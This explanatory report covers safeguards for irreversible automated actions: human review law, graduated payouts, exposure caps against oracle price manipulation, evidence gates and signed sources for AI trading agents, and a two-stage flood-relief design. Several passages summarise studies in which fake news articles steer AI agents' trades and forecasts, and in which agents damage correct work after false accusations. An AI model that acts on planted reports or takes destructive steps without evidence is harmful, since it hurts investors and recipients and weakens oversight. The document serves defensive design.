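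A company might try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. European data protection authorities have said that this doesn't count as human involvement unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole further in December 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The United Kingdom loosened its version of the rule in 2025 but kept the rights to human intervention and to contest a decision.

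The EU's AI Act covers human review before and during the action. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance, to design them so that people can oversee, override and stop them. Under the same article, overseers should stay aware of automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

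The United States has no general federal right of this kind, only rules for particular fields. Since January 2025, for example, California has required a doctor or another qualified clinician to make the decision when a health insurer refuses care as medically unnecessary, so software can't do it alone.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that requiring oversight can even do harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame to the person overseeing it. He would have agencies show that their oversight works before they rely on it. The mammography results support him, and a legislature could apply the idea fairly easily by requiring operators to insert known errors into the reviewers' queue and publish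 how many the reviewers catch.

Laws like the GDPR, which gives individuals a right to human review of some automated decisions, would not apply to most of the systems in this field. A government like Malawi's has no right to human review of its drought index unless the contract provides one, because the GDPR protects only individuals. Borrowers whose collateral is liquidated by a lending program are often individuals in the EU, and their losses seem to fit Article 22, which covers purely automated decisions with significant effects. They would still have to show that the program processed their personal data and identify someone legally responsible for it, and even a successful claim couldn't make the blockchain return the collateral.

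## Limiting what one reading can set in motion

The size of an irreversible action matters as much as the quality of the reading that triggers it. A designer who expects some readings to be wrong can limit the damage any single reading can do, even without knowing which ones will be wrong.

### Steps and slopes

Suppose a city compares two insurance policies against extreme heat. One pays $10 million if the day's highest temperature reaches 40°C and nothing otherwise. The other pays $2.5 million for each degree above 38°C, up to $10 million at 42°C.

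| Highest temperature | Step | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 39°C | nothing | $2.5 million |
| 39.95°C | nothing | $4.875 million |
| 40.05°C | $10 million | $5.125 million |
| 41°C | $10 million | $7.5 million |
| 42°C | $10 million | $10 million |

Someone who nudges the reading from 39.95 to 40.05°C gains $10 million under the step and $250,000 under the slope. An accidental instrument error of the same size changes the payout by the same amount.

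The slope spreads the gain from tampering over more days rather than removing it. If the temperature is equally likely to be anywhere between 38 and 42°C, someone who has to tamper before knowing it gains about $250,000 on average from either policy, because the nudge has a 2.5 percent chance of winning the step's $10 million. Anyone who can watch live readings, as the Paris bettors could, can wait until the reading is just short of the line before tampering, and the slope removes the reward for doing so. But a jump of 4 degrees, about the size of the first one in Paris, would turn a 38-degree day into a full payout under either policy.

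A payout that rises gradually also provides some money after a near miss. The payment from Jamaica's catastrophe bond jumped from nothing to $45 million at each box's pressure threshold. If the payment in a box with a threshold of 950 millibars had instead risen by $3 million for every millibar below 965, Jamaica would have received $18 million for a storm at Beryl's 959 millibars. Investors would have charged more for this, because weaker storms are more common.

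The slope also has drawbacks for the city. If all temperatures between 38 and 42°C are equally likely, both policies pay $5 million on average, so the slope's small payments below 40°C are offset by lower payments above it. The city receives $1.25 million on a 38.5-degree day that may have cost it nothing, and $2.5 million less than under the step on a 41-degree day when hospitals are full. If its costs jump at 40°C, perhaps because the power grid fails there, the slope adds basis risk that the step didn't have.

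Maier and Scherer (2025), in *Expectiles as basis risk-optimal payment schemes in parametric insurance*, favour payments that change continuously with the index, but they also want a simple scheme that customers understand and insurers can reuse. These aims can conflict. In their example of 50 farms insured on their combined harvest, the best payment rises much faster for a farm in the middle of the region than for one at the edge, whose harvest follows the total less closely. Giving every farm the same slope is easier to explain but fits each farm's losses less well. Stepped payments still make sense when the insurer can observe the index only in broad bands.

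A forced sale of collateral can be gradual too. In the earlier loan of $1,400 against ten tokens, suppose the oracle reports $170 while the tokens still sell for $200. A liquidator who repays the whole debt takes about 8.2 tokens, and the borrower loses $247. Repaying $200 of the debt would bring the loan back within its 80 percent limit and cost the borrower only $35. Both figures leave out the liquidator's discount. Partial sales expose the lenders to more risk, because a real fall in price may continue before the next sale.

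### Keeping the prize below the cost

If someone can multiply the price a lender's feed reports by a hundred, a slope can't protect the lender, but an *exposure cap* can. The cap limits the total that anyone can extract through one reading to less than it costs to move that reading, which keeps B in the cost condition too small for an attack to be profitable.

The losses at Tectonic, the largest lender on the Cronos blockchain, show what can happen without an effective cap. According to TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026), an attacker drove up the price of Tectonic's own token, TONIC, about a hundredfold in 20 minutes on 30 August 2026 and borrowed roughly $75 million against it. Only $305,000 of TONIC had been traded in the previous week. Tectonic lent up to 20 percent of the token's reported value, so the loan required TONIC with a reported value of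 $375 million. The same tokens were worth about $3.75 million at the price before the attack.

Users had posted only $26,000 of TONIC as collateral in all of August, so a cap of $100,000 worth of tokens at the normal price would have inconvenienced few people. It would have held the loan to $2 million after the hundredfold rise. A cap on dollars lent would have been better, because it doesn't grow when an attacker inflates the token's price. Set at 20 percent of $100,000, it would have limited the loss to $20,000.

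Cronos recovered most of the money through an unusual rollback. Its validators halted the blockchain within minutes and later restored it to its state before the attack, which also erased other people's transactions after that point. The rollback couldn't recover about $6 million that had already reached Ethereum. Cronos has at most 100 validators, so they could agree quickly, but a lender on a larger network can't count on the same rescue.

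### How low does the cap have to be?

In the pool example, an attacker spends $1 million to raise a token's price from $1 to $4, then borrows $1.6 million. Capping all loans against the token at $1 million, the same amount as the outlay, would still leave the attack profitable. Borrowing $1 million requires only 312,500 of the attacker's 500,000 tokens as collateral, and the attacker can sell the other 187,500 elsewhere at $1 each for a $187,500 profit. For this price move, the attacker breaks even at a cap of about $727,000.

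Smaller price moves cost less. Spending $250,000 raises the price to about $1.56 and buys 200,000 tokens, enough to support a $250,000 loan. The cap has to be about $247,000, a quarter of the figure that seemed safe, to make every move unprofitable.

Even that works only if arbitrageurs correct the price before the attacker can sell. If the attacker can buy, borrow and sell within one transaction, moving the price costs little more than trading fees. With a cap of $100,000, the original $1 million trade would still make nearly $68,000 before fees. So a cap this size is useful only if the lender's price source doesn't copy the pool's price at a single instant.

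The safe cap also shrinks with the pool. If depositors withdraw 90 percent of the money, the cap falls from $247,000 to less than $25,000, and a lender who doesn't notice will offer ten times the safe amount. Such withdrawals can happen quickly, as they did before the YieldBlox attack. A lender also can't assume that attackers are short of money. In the formal model of *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025), the extra loss an attacker can cause by manipulating the price behind a bet is proportional to the attacker's wealth, and an attacker who lacks wealth can use a flash loan instead.

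Firms that advise lenders use market depth to estimate what it would cost to manipulate a price. Gauntlet's *Estimating the cost of price manipulation* describes two kinds of cap. A supply cap limits how much of a token users can deposit, which protects against someone who inflates the price of their collateral. A borrow cap limits how much of a token they can borrow, which protects against someone who pushes down the price of the token they want to borrow. The estimate depends on which markets' liquidity is included. For Aave, Gauntlet bases its conservative caps mainly on liquidity on one blockchain, and its aggressive caps mainly on liquidity across all of them. The aggressive caps make sense only if traders can bring in tokens from other blockchains before the attacker finishes.

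A simple limit on deposits can be inadequate. Chaos Labs' *Supply Cap Methodology* limits deposits on Aave to half of a token's circulating supply on a network, and also uses an estimate of what manipulation would cost. The collateral at Nostra was worth so little that the half-supply limit alone would have made no difference.

Frequent revision of caps helps but takes work. In July 2026, LlamaRisk recommended cutting the supply cap for the dollar token USDe in one Aave market from 30 million to 10 million. On 30 July, its *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended doubling the cap to 20 million. Chaos Labs proposed automating some cap changes, limiting each automated increase to 30 percent, compared with 100 percent for increases made by people. Its *Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) would still leave every change in markets below $5 million to people. That is prudent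 after an automated update caused trouble with Aave's price cap, but liquidity can also disappear fastest in small markets.

When several contracts depend on the same reading, an attacker can collect from all of them. UMA therefore requires the cost of corrupting its vote to exceed the total profit from doing so. Each contract registered with UMA reports the most an attacker could gain from it, and UMA adds these amounts together. It measures the cost as the price of 51 percent of the participating tokens, which overstates the cost for voters who already own some. According to its documentation, token holders have to monitor the margin between cost and profit manually and raise fees when it narrows. The profit total also leaves out side bets in unregistered contracts. Similarly, nobody was responsible for adding up the bets and insurance contracts that depended on the Paris thermometer.

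Sometimes the safe cap is too low to be useful. With the costs in the earlier example of sensor tampering, an attacker breaks even at a payout of about $12,000, a tiny fraction of the money bet on Paris temperatures. Limiting each account wouldn't help much if one person can open several, and a limit of $12,000 for everyone together would practically close the market, so such a market needs a reading that is harder to manipulate.

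### More evidence for larger trades

An AI agent could apply the same principle by requiring more evidence before a larger trade. In their October study, Wang and Saxena propose that no single unsigned report should change an agent's position by more than a set share of its money. A limit of 5 percent of buying power would have cut the typical trade in their tests from about $16,000 to $1,000. An attacker could respond by posting 16 different fakes, so the limit would have to apply to the combined effect of all unconfirmed news over a period.

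They also suggest trading less when the agent is less sure. An agent that gives a report a 30 percent chance of being true might make 30 percent of its usual trade. This works only as well as the agent's estimate. A fake report that cites "federal investigators" may raise the agent's confidence and therefore the size of its trade.

Of Wang and Saxena's five proposals, only the team of analysts whose findings pass through an aggregator has a measured result. They haven't tested the limits on position changes and uncertain trades, the signed reports or the separate feeds. They expect firms to adopt the two limits first, because these need only an extra check and a change to the format of the agent's output.

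Tests on other kinds of agent offer some support. *PRIME* (2026) added a gate that stops an agent from going ahead without the required evidence. The gate reduced the rate of wrongful authorisations to zero in four open models, from between 0.4 and 26.7 percent of cases. But the agents then tended to stop before they had found enough evidence for a stronger conclusion. Guidance on what to look for raised one model's score from 30.1 to 45.5, so an operator who installs only the gate may get an agent that is safe but not very useful.

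A gate can prevent damage even after the agent has accepted a falsehood. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), users falsely accused agents of mistakes in correct work, and the agents often damaged that work in response. One gate blocked deletions and other irreversible steps until the agent cited evidence or a user confirmed again. It cut harmful corrections by about 72 percent, although many agents still accepted the accusation. A second confirmation would not protect against an attacker who is the user.

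The gate also needs a rule for when the evidence never arrives. The system in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) blocks an action up to three times, then allows it and records what was missing. That may be acceptable for code that a programmer can restore. If the action is an irreversible payment, the software should refer the case to a person instead, because otherwise an agent that keeps trying will eventually get the payment through.

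Relying on the model to check its own orders is riskier than checking them with separate software. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) trained a model not to commit itself based on fabricated evidence. The training worked when the answer format left room for reasoning, but could fail when the format allowed only a decision and a probability. The tests also differed in subject matter, so format may not be the whole explanation. Software that checks the order after the model has written it doesn't depend on how the question was phrased.

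Among these proposals for trading agents, hard limits outside the model have the best evidence, because they worked in Wang and Saxena's simulated market. To test whether such limits could trap investors in a stock that is falling for good reason, Wang and Saxena cut the stock's true value by 8 percent. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their investors ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had held their shares. With the automatic halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

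Conventional trading already has rules of this kind. Wang and Saxena point out that US brokers must block orders above preset credit or capital limits, and that EU rules require algorithmic traders to have a way to cancel all their unexecuted orders. They also propose requiring approval by two separate signals for large or urgent orders, but they haven't tested this.

### What a signature proves

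Requiring a trusted source gives no protection if anyone can falsely use its name. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, added fake articles to a collection of 17.4 million news stories that small AI models used to forecast events. With five fakes per question, 74 percent of the forecasts that could change crossed the 50 percent mark in the intended direction. Accepting only the 2,000 most frequent publishers cut this to 14 percent, close to the 12 percent that changed by chance. When the fakes carried the name of an accepted publisher, the rate rose to 77 percent.

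The same fakes had almost the same effect on the models whether their labels named a major news agency or an obscure website. The software around the model therefore has to check the source, using something harder to copy than a name.

A digital signature can provide this. The publisher signs each report with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed it and whether the text has changed. Wang and Saxena propose that agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, such as an official filing with the US securities regulator, but they note that "a signature binds origin, not truth". The false bitcoin prices at Ostium, for instance, carried an authorised signature.

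Requiring company signatures also excludes much of the most important news. A company is unlikely to sign a report that its chief executive is under arrest, and a journalist who exposes its fraud can't sign on its behalf. The agent could accept signed reports from news organisations as well, but then it would have to trust their reporting and security. Wang and Saxena note that the infrastructure for company signatures doesn't exist yet.

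### Flood relief in two stages

Suppose an aid agency wants an AI agent to pay $2,000 to each household in a flooded village. Each village has 100 households and one river gauge. When the gauge passes a set level, the agent pays every household $200. It pays the remaining $1,800 once a satellite image shows standing water and 12 more hours pass without a valid objection. Households that receive too little can appeal to a person.

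The hypothetical record below covers 1,000 village-seasons, 100 of them with a flood. The gauge triggers in 90 of the floods and in 45 of the 900 dry seasons. The satellite confirms 72 of those 90 floods and wrongly confirms three of the 45 false alarms.

| | Gauge releases $2,000 at once | Two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded villages paid in full before appeals | 90 | 72 |
| Flooded villages paid only the first $200 per household | 0 | 18 |
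| Flooded villages paid nothing | 10 | 10 |
| Money sent to dry villages | $9 million | $1.44 million |

The second stage saves $7.56 million, but 28 villages have to appeal instead of ten. If three quarters of them succeed, seven remain underpaid. The agency should therefore spend some of the savings on making appeals easy, by requiring no bond and letting the reviewer consult photographs and question the gauge's trigger level. It should also visit a few villages that nobody has complained about, because people who have just lost their homes may not appeal.

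The first payment limits how much people can gain by tampering with the gauge. A false alarm pays one household $200, and the whole village $20,000 instead of $200,000. In the earlier example, tampering costs $5,500 on average, including the expected penalty. At that cost, a village acting together would still profit unless the first payment were below $55 per household, which may be too little to help anyone. The agency could accept that risk or add a second gauge. The full payment should also stay below what a flooded household typically loses, so that nobody gains by letting water into their own home.

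The agent reads reports, matches them to villages and prepares payments. Separate software holds the money, checks the gauge's signature and the satellite record, and limits first payments to, say, $200,000 a day. A false report written to fool the model therefore can't release the $1,800. If someone forged high readings from every gauge in the country, the agent could pay only ten villages before a person had to raise the limit. A real national flood would also reach the limit, so someone with the authority to raise it must be on duty at night.

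An objection should send the payment to a person for review, because cancelling it automatically would let anyone block a neighbour's relief. The worst floods may wash the gauge away, so if it stops reporting during heavy rain, the software should prompt an urgent check of the satellite image. Cutting the gauge's wire would then lead to an inspection rather than a payment.

### What each safeguard costs

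| Failure | Safeguard | Cost | New failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss, or a small nudge across a line | Graduated payout | Small false payments and a more complicated contract | A nudge pays something on more days |
| One faulty or corrupted instrument | Median of several | More instruments to maintain | Instruments with a shared fault outvote a correct one |
| Accurate reading, wrong outcome | A different kind of evidence | More data and slower payment | Requiring both kinds adds misses |
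| Brief distortion | Delay with a second check, or an average | Late action | People exploit the old value |
| Sudden false jump | Rate limit or halt | Slow response to real jumps | A badly set limit creates a false reading |
| Forged report | Signed source | Key management, and unsigned news goes unused | A stolen key makes a lie look genuine |
| A reading worth more than it costs to move | Exposure cap | Smaller loans, bets or relief payments | The cap becomes unsafe when liquidity falls |
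| False news that persuades an agent | More evidence for larger actions | Slow response to real news | Attackers split one large action into many small ones |
| Agent that ignores its instructions | Hard limit outside the model | Some good actions blocked | A limit that sells automatically can deepen a crash |
| False trigger | Human review before action | Staff and time | Reviewers copy the system's answer |
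| Missed victim | Appeal | Higher total payments | People who don't appeal stay unpaid |
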